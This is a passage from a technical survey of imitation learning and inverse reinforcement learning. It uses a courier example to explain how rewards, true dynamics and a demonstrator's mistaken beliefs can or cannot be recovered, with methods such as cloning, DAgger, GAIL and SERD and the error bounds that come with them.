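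The hospital test used about 100,000 transitions from 1,684 intensive care admissions in Boston, all of patients with low blood pressure. The researchers grouped the patients' conditions into 36 states by oxygen, blood pressure, kidney function and consciousness. The four actions were fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure, both or neither. The reward was 60, minus 10 for each step down in oxygen, blood pressure or kidney function. A treatment counted as one that clinicians take in a given state if they chose it there at least 5% of the time.

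The score of 100% is unsurprising because the constraints force the estimated dynamics to favour the treatments that clinicians used. Nobody knows the true dynamics of these patients, so the test measures agreement with clinicians and can't show whether the patients would have done better. In one state where clinicians never gave fluids alone, counting made all 36 next states equally likely. Maximum entropy predicted one next state with certainty, which Benac and colleagues reasonably call unrealistic. Their own method spread probability almost evenly, ranking some states slightly above others.

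Everything the method infers from a choice depends on the reward being right. Benac and colleagues argue that it is much easier for doctors to say what a good outcome is than to predict how a body will respond, but the researchers accept that other formulas for the reward would be just as valid. Suppose the courier always takes the road because the penalty for the delay is only 0.5. A learner that assumes this penalty is 2 will conclude that the bridge works at most 80% of the time, when it actually works 90% of the time.

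A small log can also mislead the learner. If a courier considers the two routes equally good and picks one at random each day, there is a 6% chance that five logged trips all use the same route, and the learner would then treat the other route as bad. According to the paper's appendix, the artificial logs included every near-optimal action in each state they covered, so this problem didn't arise in the tests.

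### Inferring what the demonstrator believes

Inferring the dynamics also requires the demonstrator's beliefs to be correct. A courier who always takes the route they think is best, but wrongly thinks the bridge works 70% of the time, will avoid it, and the learner will again conclude that p is at most 0.8. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2023) distinguishes its demonstrator, who may be unsure which action is best, from one who is mistaken about the world. A mistaken demonstrator's choices are better evidence of their mistaken beliefs than of the true dynamics.

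The Boltzmann courier shows how to recover it. The learner knows that D = 10 and c = 2, and sees the road chosen on 73% of trips. The log of the ratio between the two shares, log(0.73 / 0.27), is 1, and at β = 1 this equals the road's advantage:

(1 − p) × 10 − 2 = 1, so p = 0.7

This p is the courier's belief, whereas the bridge really works 90% of the time. With 1,000 logged trips, the standard error of the believed p is about 0.007. The standard error of the real success rate, estimated from the same log, is about 0.018, which is larger because only 269 of the trips used the bridge. However, the inferred belief depends on the assumed β. If the courier's β is really 2, the same 73% implies a believed p of 0.75.

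In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) extend this to longer tasks with inverse soft Q-learning. They assume that the demonstrator follows a Boltzmann policy and plans with its own model of the dynamics, P_A. The learner knows the rewards of several training tasks and has a log of states and actions from each. It ignores the next states because they show what happened rather than what the demonstrator expected.

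The learner fits one Q-function for each task, and a single P_A for all of them, by minimising

−Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ [Q(s, a) − Σₛ′ P_A(s′ | s, a)(R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))]²

The first sum runs over the logged actions and is small when the Q-functions fit them well. The second runs over states and actions, and is zero when each Q-function satisfies the soft Bellman equation under P_A. The number ρ sets how heavily the learner penalises violations of this equation. If the state space is continuous, the learner checks the equation only at a random sample of states.

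An earlier method, from *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration* (Golub, Chase and Yu, 2013), estimates the internal model of someone using a brain–machine interface, which turns brain signals into movement. According to Reddy and colleagues, it requires linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward, and assumes that the user's sensory feedback is delayed. Inverse soft Q-learning drops these restrictions.

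### Why one task is not enough

If all the demonstrations come from one task, the learner can explain them by attributing absurd beliefs to the demonstrator. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a person steering towards a target, whose actions would fit the belief that every action leads straight to it. Adding demonstrations with a second target elsewhere rules this out, because one action can't lead straight to both.

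The courier's 73% is similarly ambiguous if the learner doesn't know q, the courier's belief about how often the road works. The learner can infer only that q − p = 0.3, so the courier might believe that the road works 100% of the time and the bridge 70%, or that the road works 80% of the time and the bridge 50%. Doubling the parcel's value doesn't help, because the choice still depends only on the difference. The learner can distinguish the two sets of beliefs with a task that lets the courier decline the job and receive 9.2 instead. The courier would accept 29% of the time with the first set and 5% with the second.

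Larger problems need many tasks. With 10 states and 4 actions, the dynamics have 360 unknowns and a policy has 30 numbers, as counted earlier, so the learner needs at least 12 tasks, and more if some overlap. A task adds nothing if its reward differs from another's only by potential shaping on the state actually reached, because the demonstrator behaves the same in both, whatever it believes about the dynamics.

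Another way to narrow the possibilities is to assume that the demonstrator's beliefs are not too far from reality. Reddy and colleagues try assuming that the demonstrator expects each action to do what some available action really does. For instance, a person could think the left button moves the character down, but not that it teleports the character across the map. In simulations on a 7 by 7 grid with users who had the buttons mixed up, the inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. The added assumption helped when users had the same confusion everywhere, and had mixed effects when the confusion varied from square to square.

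Knowing the users' beliefs can also fix reward inference. On the same grid, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning failed to find the reward from the confused users' behaviour when the users were assumed to know the real dynamics, but succeeded when it used the beliefs inferred from other tasks.

### Lunar Lander

Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the game's nine possible landing sites served as a separate task. After a short practice, each participant played 45 episodes alone and 45 with assistance, in an order that varied between participants.

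The learner represented a player's beliefs as a mixture of 100 versions of the game's physics. Game speed mattered far more than the other settings, and the speed that best explained the players' actions was slower than the real one. This fits the researchers' observation that players seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground.

When the player presses a button, the assistance system uses these beliefs to predict where the player expects the craft to go. It then takes the action that would bring the real craft closest to that point. This doesn't require knowing which landing site the player is aiming for.

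With assistance, participants landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their rating of the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7. They also switched between actions 84 times per minute instead of 18, and the craft moved 30% more slowly.

The results show that the inferred model is useful, but they are weaker evidence that it describes what players believe. A slower craft is easier for anyone with ordinary reflexes to fly, and the study compared assistance only with no assistance, not with a slower game. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. Each participant's assistance used a model inferred from earlier participants' play, so it relied on an error that players shared. The researchers later checked that each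 person's own play led to the same model.

### Tennis serves

Professional tennis is well suited to studying mistaken beliefs because the reward is fairly clear and the players have strong incentives to choose well. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) study whether top players aim their serves to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The dynamics are the probability that a serve lands in and the probability that the server then wins the rally. These probabilities depend on the serve's direction, the score and the directions of the last two first serves.

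Game theory predicts that a server who mixes directions in equilibrium should be equally likely to win the game with each of them, since otherwise the server could win more often by using the better one more. Anderson and colleagues rejected this prediction for most of the elite players they analysed. They then computed the best serve in every situation, assuming the receiver did not adapt. With these serves, Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic would rise from 71% to 91.5%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to 93.7%. The gains are large partly because tennis scoring magnifies small differences. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games instead of 50%.

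To find out why the players fell short, Anderson and colleagues estimated the probabilities twice, once from what happened after each serve and once from the servers' choices. The second estimate gives the beliefs under which those choices make sense. In most cases, a model of a server who thinks only about winning the current point fitted best, and under the inferred beliefs the players' serves were nearly optimal. The researchers conclude that the main problem is wrong beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses, not an inability to optimise.

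The inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the server is assumed to plan, just as the courier's depend on β. A model in which servers plan for the whole game implied overly pessimistic beliefs and was nearly always rejected when tested against the data. An aim that the model leaves out, such as saving energy, could also look like a false belief.

Other researchers dispute that servers choose suboptimally. Walker and Wooders found in 2001 that serves to the left and right won equally often, and a 2023 study of nearly 500,000 serves by Gauriot, Page and Wooders reached the same conclusion. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference in findings to their including a third serve direction and treating each service game as one connected problem. They still found gains after allowing for errors in their estimated probabilities, but they don't advise players to adopt the computed strategy,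 because an opponent would eventually learn to predict it.

### Recovering the dynamics from an agent that meets many goals

A learner can find out more by giving an agent new goals and seeing how it responds. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that anyone could reconstruct the dynamics from the policy of any agent that is good at enough goals.

Suppose the courier returns to the depot after each trip and must cross the bridge ten times. Beforehand, the courier chooses between two goals: at most k parcels arrive, or more than k arrive. If p = 0.9, the best choice is "more than k" for every k up to 8 and "at most k" from 9 onwards. A switch between 8 and 9 shows that p is between 0.84 and 0.93. With 100 crossings, the range would be only about 0.01 wide.

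The theorem applies this idea to every transition. It assumes a finite environment with fixed dynamics and at least two actions, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must follow a deterministic policy and achieve every goal with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The policy then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

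√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a bridge with p = 0.9, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 100 gives an error of at most 0.045. Even at δ = 0.5 the bound is only 0.06, so an agent that often fails can still reveal a lot if its goals are long enough. The bound is less informative for rare events. If the bridge collapses once in a thousand trips, the first agent's bound is about 0.005, five times the probability of a collapse, so the agent may know nothing about collapses.

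Richens and colleagues also prove that even an optimal policy puts no bounds on the dynamics if the agent pursues only immediate outcomes. They note that a learner needs to see behaviour under several goals to determine the environment, much as in inverse reinforcement learning it needs to see behaviour in several environments to determine the reward.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents on random trajectories and then recovered the dynamics from the agents' choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) also starts from the observation that general agents don't perform equally well at everything. It replaces the single guarantee with one for each transition, based on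 how well the agent does on short goals that involve that transition.

Richens and colleagues conclude that any method that trains a general agent must also teach it a model of the world. Their theorem supports this in the sense that the agent's policy contains the information in such a model, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that see only part of the state, which includes most agents outside games and simulations.

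The theorem recovers the real dynamics because it requires the agent to do nearly as well as possible in the real environment. If the agent instead does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same questions recover that model. A courier who believes the bridge works 70% of the time would switch to "at most" at k = 7 instead of k = 9. If the bridge really works 90% of the time, that courier would achieve the k = 7 goal only 7% of the time.

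## Both unknown: copying the demonstrator without recovering either

A learner that knows neither what a parcel is worth nor how often the bridge is open can still copy the courier by taking the road on 27% of trips, the courier's rate in the log. Behavioural cloning, the supervised learning of actions from states, needs only this log. It suits behaviour that is hard to write as a formula, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup (an example from the survey *Physical AI*, 2026).

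Cloning doesn't need the dynamics because they drop out of the calculation. The logarithm of the trajectory probability given earlier is a sum:

log P(τ) = log I(s₀) + Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Only the middle term depends on the policy. Whatever P is, the learner can make the demonstrations as probable as possible by minimising the log loss, −Σ log π(a | s), which doesn't involve the reward. When there are few states, the solution is to take each action as often as the demonstrator took it in that state. With 1,000 logged trips, the learner's road share will typically be within about 1.4 percentage points of the courier's. The log loss doesn't constrain the policy in states that no demonstration covers.

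### How small errors compound

The courier's single decision is easy to copy, but longer tasks are harder. Suppose the courier follows a route with H = 100 junctions and earns 1 at each junction for staying on it. At each junction on the route, a clone makes the wrong turn with probability ε. A wrong turn takes it onto streets the demonstrations never covered, and in the worst case it never returns to the route.

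The probability that the first wrong turn comes at junction t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and the clone then loses the remaining H − t + 1 rewards. Its expected loss is

Σₜ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ (H − t + 1) ≤ εH(H + 1)/2 ≤ εH²

One factor of H comes from the number of chances to go wrong, and the other from the number of rewards each mistake can lose. With ε = 0.001, the clone loses 4.9 on a route of 100 junctions and 18.8 on a route of 200. If it could always rejoin the route by the next junction, it would lose only 0.1 on the shorter route and 0.2 on the longer one. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives this short version of an argument that Ross and Bagnell made rigorous in 2010.

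A clone that recovers from wrong turns and one that doesn't can both score 99.9% on an ordinary accuracy test that uses the courier's own route. Low imitation error therefore doesn't guarantee success once the policy runs on its own, as *Physical AI* warns.

To do better, the learner usually needs something besides the log, such as a demonstrator who answers questions, an environment to practise in, or a written model of P.

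### Asking the demonstrator

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects the missing examples by letting the learner make its mistakes. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the loop:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

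If the clone keeps ending up in the same side street, the courier will soon have explained how to get out. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced this method, DAgger, and tested it on two video games. The expert was a human for steering a car in Super Tux Kart and a near-optimal planner for playing Super Mario Bros. DAgger outperformed earlier approaches in both games.

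How much DAgger helps depends on whether mistakes can be undone. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines a recoverability parameter μ, the most extra loss that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's loss is then of order μHε instead of H²ε. If a wrong turn never sets the courier back more than two junctions, μ is 2 and the bound for the 100-junction route is about 0.2. If the wrong turn leads onto a motorway with no exits, μ can be close to H, and the guarantee is no better than for cloning.

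The demonstrator also has to be available and to judge situations they would never have got into. Foster and colleagues note that this can be costly or infeasible, and that copying from fixed logs remains the dominant approach.

### Practising in a simulator

A learner that can't question the courier may still be able to drive the route in a simulator and see where its mistakes lead. Adversarial imitation uses these trials to match how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. For a policy π, this state-action distribution, or occupancy measure, is

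ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s | π)

Matching the demonstrator's distribution over state-action pairs is feature matching with a separate feature for each pair, so two policies with the same distribution have the same value under every reward defined on those pairs.

Exact matching works badly with limited data. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) points out that most pairs in a large environment will be missing from the demonstrations, so an exact match would force the learner to avoid them all. The paper's method, GAIL, uses a classifier D(s, a), which estimates the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. In the form given by *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018), the classifier maximises

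E_demonstrator[log D(s, a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s, a))]

and the learner changes its policy to make that maximum as small as possible. This amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives this form, along with an entropy bonus for the learner.

Suppose the learner at the depot starts by taking each route half the time. The best classifier is D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ_E is the courier's distribution and ρ_π is the learner's, so D is 0.59 for the bridge and 0.35 for the road. If the learner's reward is log D, the bridge has the higher reward and the learner shifts towards it. Once the learner takes the road 27% of the time, as the courier does, D is 0.5 for both routes and their rewards are equal. GAIL ends with a policy that matches the courier's and a reward that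 contains no information about what the courier wants.

On the longer route, the classifier can recognise streets that the courier never uses. A learner that takes a wrong turn gets a low reward at every junction off the route, so it learns to return, even though no demonstration shows how. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* that adversarial imitation often outperforms cloning by a wide margin in experiments.

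### What knowing the dynamics is worth

Rajaraman and colleagues bound the ε in H²ε after N demonstrations for a problem with S states, where the demonstrator may follow a different rule at each of the H steps. If the demonstrator is deterministic, a clone can err only in a state that no demonstration visited at that step. If the demonstrator reaches a state with probability q, the chance that all N demonstrations miss it and the next trajectory includes it is q(1 − q)ᴺ, which is always below 1/N. Summing this over the S states gives an error of at most S/N per step, and multiplying by H² gives a loss of order SH²/N.

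Rajaraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can improve on this order, even if it can query the demonstrator as DAgger does. In a state it has never visited, the learner has no information about what the demonstrator would do or where any action leads. DAgger's better bound applies only where mistakes are easy to correct.

If the learner knows P, it can work out which actions lead back from an unfamiliar state to familiar ones. Their algorithm for this case, MIMIC-MD, copies the demonstrator exactly in the states that the demonstrations cover. Elsewhere, it chooses actions that bring its state-action distribution close to an estimate of the demonstrator's. Knowing P also improves that estimate. The learner can calculate how often the demonstrator follows any path through covered states, and only has to estimate the rest from data. The loss is at most of order

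min{ SH^1.5 / N, H√(S/N) }

With S = 50, H = 100 and N = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 50 out of a possible 100 if the learner doesn't know the dynamics, and 5 if it does. A learner that doesn't know the dynamics would need 100,000 demonstrations to reach a bound of 5. In general, knowing P reduces the loss by a factor of at least √H.

These figures assume a finite number of states and actions and a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The benefit of knowing P also depends on the demonstrator being deterministic. For a demonstrator who chooses actions at random, as the Boltzmann courier does, Rajaraman and colleagues do not prove a better bound with P than without it.

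*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) later showed that a learner who knows P can't avoid a loss of order H^1.5/N in the worst case, so the power of H can't be improved. That result allows for a poor demonstrator. If the demonstrator is optimal, the loss can fall to order 1/N, with no dependence on H, but the proof covers only problems with three states and rewards at the last step.

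### Learning the dynamics first

A simulator can replace the written model if the learner uses it often enough. Xu and colleagues' algorithm, MB-TAIL, first explores without any reward until it has a model of P that predicts the value of every policy under every reward to within a small error. It then splits the demonstrations in half to get a good estimate of the demonstrator's state-action distribution.

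The method trains a clone on the first half of the demonstrations and runs it in the environment. While the clone stays in states that those demonstrations cover, it does what a deterministic demonstrator would do, so these runs are as informative as new demonstrations and take none of the demonstrator's time. The method uses the second half to estimate how often the demonstrator visits other states. Finally, an adversary looks for the reward under which the learner falls furthest short of the estimated distribution, and the learner plans for that reward in its model. These two steps repeat until neither side can gain much.

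The table gives the number of trajectories that guarantee a loss of at most ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. The figures are for S = 50, H = 100, four actions (A = 4) and ε = 0.5. OAL is online apprenticeship learning, the earlier method that adds an exploration bonus.

| Method | Demonstrations | Interactions | Demonstrations in the example | Interactions in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
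| Cloning | H²S/ε | none | 1 million | none |
| OAL | H²S/ε² | H⁴S²A/ε² | 2 million | 4 trillion |
| MB-TAIL | H^1.5 S/ε | H³S²A/ε² | 100,000 | 40 billion |

MB-TAIL needs as few demonstrations as the best known method for a learner that is given P. It needs 900,000 fewer demonstrations than cloning but uses 40 billion simulated trajectories, or about 44,000 for each demonstration saved. That might be worthwhile for a fast simulator but not for a real vehicle. Estimating P from the demonstrations alone is far worse. With P estimated this way, the guarantee for Abbeel and Ng's feature matching would require more than 10²³ demonstrations.

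These are worst-case guarantees, and far fewer interactions can still be useful. Xu and colleagues tested the methods on Reset Cliff, a small problem known to be hard for imitators, with 100 demonstrations and up to 2,000 interactions. MB-TAIL did better than OAL with the same number of interactions. Once it had more than 500 interactions, it also did better than two older methods that don't interact with the environment.

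The theorem relies on the same assumptions as MIMIC-MD, including a deterministic demonstrator, and its dependence on S² makes it useless for large state spaces. Xu and colleagues remove the dependence on S for a learner that already knows which states are interchangeable. Other results replace S with the number of features, d. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists one for linear problems that needs about H²d/ε² demonstrations and H⁴d³/ε² interactions.

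### Cloning without a penalty for length

Foster and colleagues found that cloning can often avoid the factor H² without any extra access. In the classic argument, this factor comes from measuring error one step at a time and assuming the worst after each mistake. Foster and colleagues instead measure error over whole trajectories.

Let ρ be the probability that a deterministic demonstrator and the learner disagree at least once in a trajectory. The learner's loss is at most Rρ, where R is the largest possible total reward. Until the first disagreement, both are in the same states, so ρ measured on the demonstrator's trajectories stays the same when the learner chooses the actions.

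The log loss makes ρ small, because minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood over whole trajectories. If the learner chooses among |Π| candidate policies and one of them is the demonstrator's, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss after n demonstrations is at most

8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n

H doesn't appear in the bound. A longer route offers more chances to go wrong, but each demonstration also contains more evidence. Suppose a wrong candidate differs from the courier at a random 1% of junctions. A demonstration with 10 junctions reveals a difference about 10% of the time, and one with 100 junctions does so 63% of the time.

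This result is consistent with Rajaraman and colleagues' proof that a loss of order SH²/N is unavoidable, because the two results are about different sets of policies. If the courier follows the same rule at every step, log |Π| is S log A, or 69 for 50 states and four actions. If the rule can differ between steps, there are 100 rules to learn and log |Π| is 6,931. With R = 100 and 10,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants, the bound is 0.7 in the first case and 69 in the second, which is of the same order as Rajaraman and colleagues' 50. Keeping the rule the same at every step therefore reduces the bound by a factor of H, whereas knowing P reduces it by a factor of √H. Neural-network policies usually share their parameters across steps, so they are closer to the first case.

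R must also stay fixed as the task gets longer. If every step has a reward, R and the loss both grow with H, though not with H². A demonstrator who chooses at random is harder to copy, because the loss falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with H² when every step has a reward.

Foster and colleagues tested their theory by training clones with the same network architecture as the expert and scaling the rewards so that the expert's total didn't depend on the length of the task. In Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game Beamrider, longer episodes didn't noticeably increase the loss. When the task was to close brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length, which they attribute to longer strings requiring a more complex policy.

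They also prove that when policies share parameters across steps, there are sets of candidate policies for which querying the demonstrator can't improve on log-loss cloning. It can still help with other sets. In one two-step example, the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second action corrects any mistake. A clone has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger only has to learn the correction.

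### When the demonstrator is not among the candidates

The guarantee assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. This is false if the courier listens to the radio and the learner can't hear it. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that the horizon H then matters again. They measure the difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's trajectories by the squared Hellinger distance, as Foster and colleagues do in their proof. Even if the best available policy is within ε² of the demonstrator, log-loss cloning may choose one at a distance of order ε²H. With ε² = 0.001 and H = 100, that is about 0.1.

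A different estimator avoids this growth, but its optimisation is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that a factor of order H is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including the usual methods that query the demonstrator.

To explain why querying so often helps in practice, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that distance from the demonstrator is the wrong measure when the learner can't copy the demonstrator anyway. For example, a teacher might solve 99 problems in 100 by a method too advanced for the student and the other one by a simple method the student could learn. A fixed set of the teacher's solutions then contains very little that the student can use. If the student instead attempts the simple method and asks how likely the teacher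 would be to write that solution, it gets useful feedback every time. This advantage exists even when H = 1, where errors can't compound.

In their experiments on arithmetic and mathematics, the expert was a language model that they had improved by reinforcement learning, and the student was the same model before that training. Supervised copying matched the expert, and letting the student query it didn't further improve accuracy or speed. When the solutions came from a source the student couldn't represent, such as a much stronger model, supervised copying fell well short. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee that querying succeeds in such cases holds only if the expert's preferences agree with the reward, or depart from it in ways that the student can't reproduce. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) adds that smaller networks benefit when the learner both queries the expert and learns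 values instead of actions, but not when it does only one of these.

### Continuous actions

A clone can exactly match the courier's choice between left and right, but it will almost never exactly match the courier's steering angle. The two then disagree on every trajectory, so ρ is 1 and Foster and colleagues' bound is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors in use that are exponentially larger in H than its errors on the demonstrations. This can happen even when the demonstrator is also smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. The result holds however the learner processes the log, so inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction doesn't avoid the problem.

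The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's policy is stable in its own world and unstable in the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would imitate the demonstrator badly. Any smooth policy that imitates well is unstable in one of the worlds, where small errors grow at every step. A learner that knew the dynamics would know which world it was in, and Simchowitz and colleagues note that their result depends on the learner not knowing them. In such systems, knowing P can help by far more than a factor of √H.

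More complex policies can avoid the problem. Action chunking commits the policy to several actions at a time, which leaves fewer decisions at which errors can compound. A diffusion policy generates an action by gradually removing noise, so its randomness can vary from state to state. In simulations of a deliberately difficult system, diffusion policies accumulated less error than standard cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced it further. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both chunking and broader demonstrations. If the system itself is unstable, no method that relies only on logged demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. Many real tasks are easier than the worst case. Walker2d also has continuous actions,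 yet Foster and colleagues found that performance there did not worsen as the task got longer.

### Changed dynamics

All these guarantees assume that the learner acts in the same environment as the demonstrator. If the bridge starts to fail half the time, for example, a clone of the courier still takes the road on 27% of trips.

A learner that matches states instead of actions does adapt. The courier delivered 92.7% of parcels, and the learner must take the road on 85% of trips to match that figure with a bridge that works half the time. This is close to the 95% that the real courier would choose. A different courier, who values a delivery at only 1 and has a delay penalty of 1.1, would behave identically at the original bridge but take the road on only 35% of trips at the unreliable one. The learner would still choose 85%. No method that has only the old demonstrations and the new dynamics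 can be right about both couriers, because it has the same information in both cases.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitation when the dynamics change. It assumes that the learner also has trajectories from the test environment, without action labels. The learner can use these to locate the new states, but not to infer what the demonstrator would want in them.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

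The guarantees also compare the learner with the demonstrator, who may be far from optimal. Foster and colleagues do not assume that the expert is good, and a learner that perfectly copies a bad driver will also drive badly.

Improving on the demonstrator is most promising when the demonstrator's mistakes are random. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume that the demonstrator follows a good policy but replaces each action with a random one with probability η. The learner tries to do as well as the good policy. If η = 0.05 and the task has H = 100 steps, only about one demonstration in 170 contains no errors, and few of the others show what the good policy would do late in the task. Once η exceeds roughly 1/H, any method that has only the log needs a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with H.

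A learner that can query the noisy demonstrator needs a number of rounds that grows only as H². The learner runs its own policy, without noise, and asks about the states it reaches, so the demonstrator's earlier mistakes no longer lead it into the wrong states. This approach clearly outperformed cloning in tests on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with an expert that was wrong 20% of the time, and on school mathematics problems. The main theory assumes that the learner knows the noise. Sriraman and colleagues extend it to unknown noise, provided that the good policy is deterministic and its action remains more common than any single error.

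At the depot, the equivalent is to always take the bridge, the courier's most common action, which earns 9. That beats the courier's 8.73 if the road trips are mistakes, but falls short of the courier's 9.31 if the courier takes the road in response to something the learner can't see. An exact clone earns 8.73 either way. The log is the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell whether always taking the bridge improves on the courier.

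Removing noise can even reduce what the learner earns when the demonstrator is consistently wrong. The courier who wrongly believes that the bridge works only 70% of the time takes the road on 73% of trips and earns 8.27 on average. A learner that always takes this courier's most common action uses the road every time and earns 8. The courier takes the bridge, which is the better route, on the other 27% of trips, but without the reward the learner has no reason to prefer it.

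## Both unknown: estimating reward and dynamics together

The courier who wrongly believes that the bridge works 70% of the time takes the road on 73% of trips. To do better than this courier, a learner must tell the mistaken belief apart from the dislike of delay. Suppose the learner knows that a delivery is worth 10, but knows neither the delay penalty c nor p, the courier's estimate of how often the bridge works. A road share of 73% means that the road's advantage, 10(1 − p) − c, is 1, so

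c = 10(1 − p) − 1

Every pair of values on this line explains the trips equally well, but the pairs lead to different predictions. If the town rebuilds the bridge and everyone knows it will never close again, the delay is the only difference between the routes.

| Courier's belief p before the repair | Delay penalty c that fits | Road share after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 27% |
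| 0.7 (the truth) | 2 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 5% |

As in the earlier example, a learner that assumes the courier knew the true figure of 90% infers that c = 0. It therefore predicts a road share of 50% after the repair, but the true share is 12%.

Before the repair, the same mistake lowers the learner's reward. With c = 0, the learner values the road at 10 and the bridge at 9, so it always takes the road. Under the courier's real reward it earns 8, less than the courier's own 8.27. A learner that instead attributes the courier's choices to the false belief takes the bridge and earns 9.

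Larger problems have the same trade-off. Cao and colleagues' formula, which gives every reward that could produce a given Boltzmann policy, works for any P. If the reward is unrestricted, the learner can therefore pick any belief about the dynamics and still find a reward that fits the behaviour exactly.

### Fitting everything to one log

Herman and colleagues' method, simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics (SERD), searches for the reward R, real dynamics P and subjective dynamics P_A that together make the whole log most probable. The log-likelihood is the same sum as in behavioural cloning, but the policy π comes from solving the soft Bellman equation with R and P_A. The logged actions are therefore evidence about R and P_A, while the logged next states are evidence about P.

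The learner climbs this likelihood by gradient steps. For a parameter θ of the reward or of the subjective dynamics, and with β = 1, the gradient for one logged action is

∂log π(a | s)/∂θ = ∂Q(s, a)/∂θ − Σₐ′ π(a′ | s) ∂Q(s, a′)/∂θ

An action becomes more likely if the change in θ raises its value by more than the average over the available actions. The derivative of Q follows from the soft Bellman equation:

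∂Q(s, a)/∂θ = ∂R(s, a)/∂θ + γ Σₛ′ [∂P_A(s′ | s, a)/∂θ] V(s′) + γ Σₛ′ P_A(s′ | s, a) Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) ∂Q(s′, a′)/∂θ

The first term is the direct change in the reward. The second is the change in the probability the demonstrator assigns to each next state, weighted by that state's value. The third carries both changes back from later steps. If θ is a reward parameter, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to the feature counts of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

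The derivative appears on both sides of the equation, as V does in the Bellman equation, and Herman and colleagues prove that it can be computed the same way, by starting from any initial value and repeating the calculation until it converges. Each parameter update then takes four steps.

1. Solve the soft Bellman equation for the current reward and subjective dynamics.
2. Repeat the derivative formula until it converges.
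3. Add up the gradients of all logged actions and next states.
4. Move the parameters a little in that direction.

For the courier, a logged road trip has a gradient of −10π(bridge) with respect to p and −π(bridge) with respect to c. A logged bridge trip has gradients of 10π(road) and π(road). The ratio is always ten to one, so the search can move p and c only in one direction or its opposite, and it stops wherever it meets the line. Starting at p = 0.5 and c = 0, it ends near p = 0.90 and c = 0.04, but starting at p = 0.5 and c = 5, it ends near p = 0.40 and c = 4.99. The outcomes of the logged bridge trips bear only on the real success rate, so a joint likelihood doesn't by itself separate beliefs from reward.

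### The satellite-map experiments

In their experiments, Herman and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the demonstrator knew the real dynamics, so P_A and P were the same. Actions and next states then both provide evidence about P.

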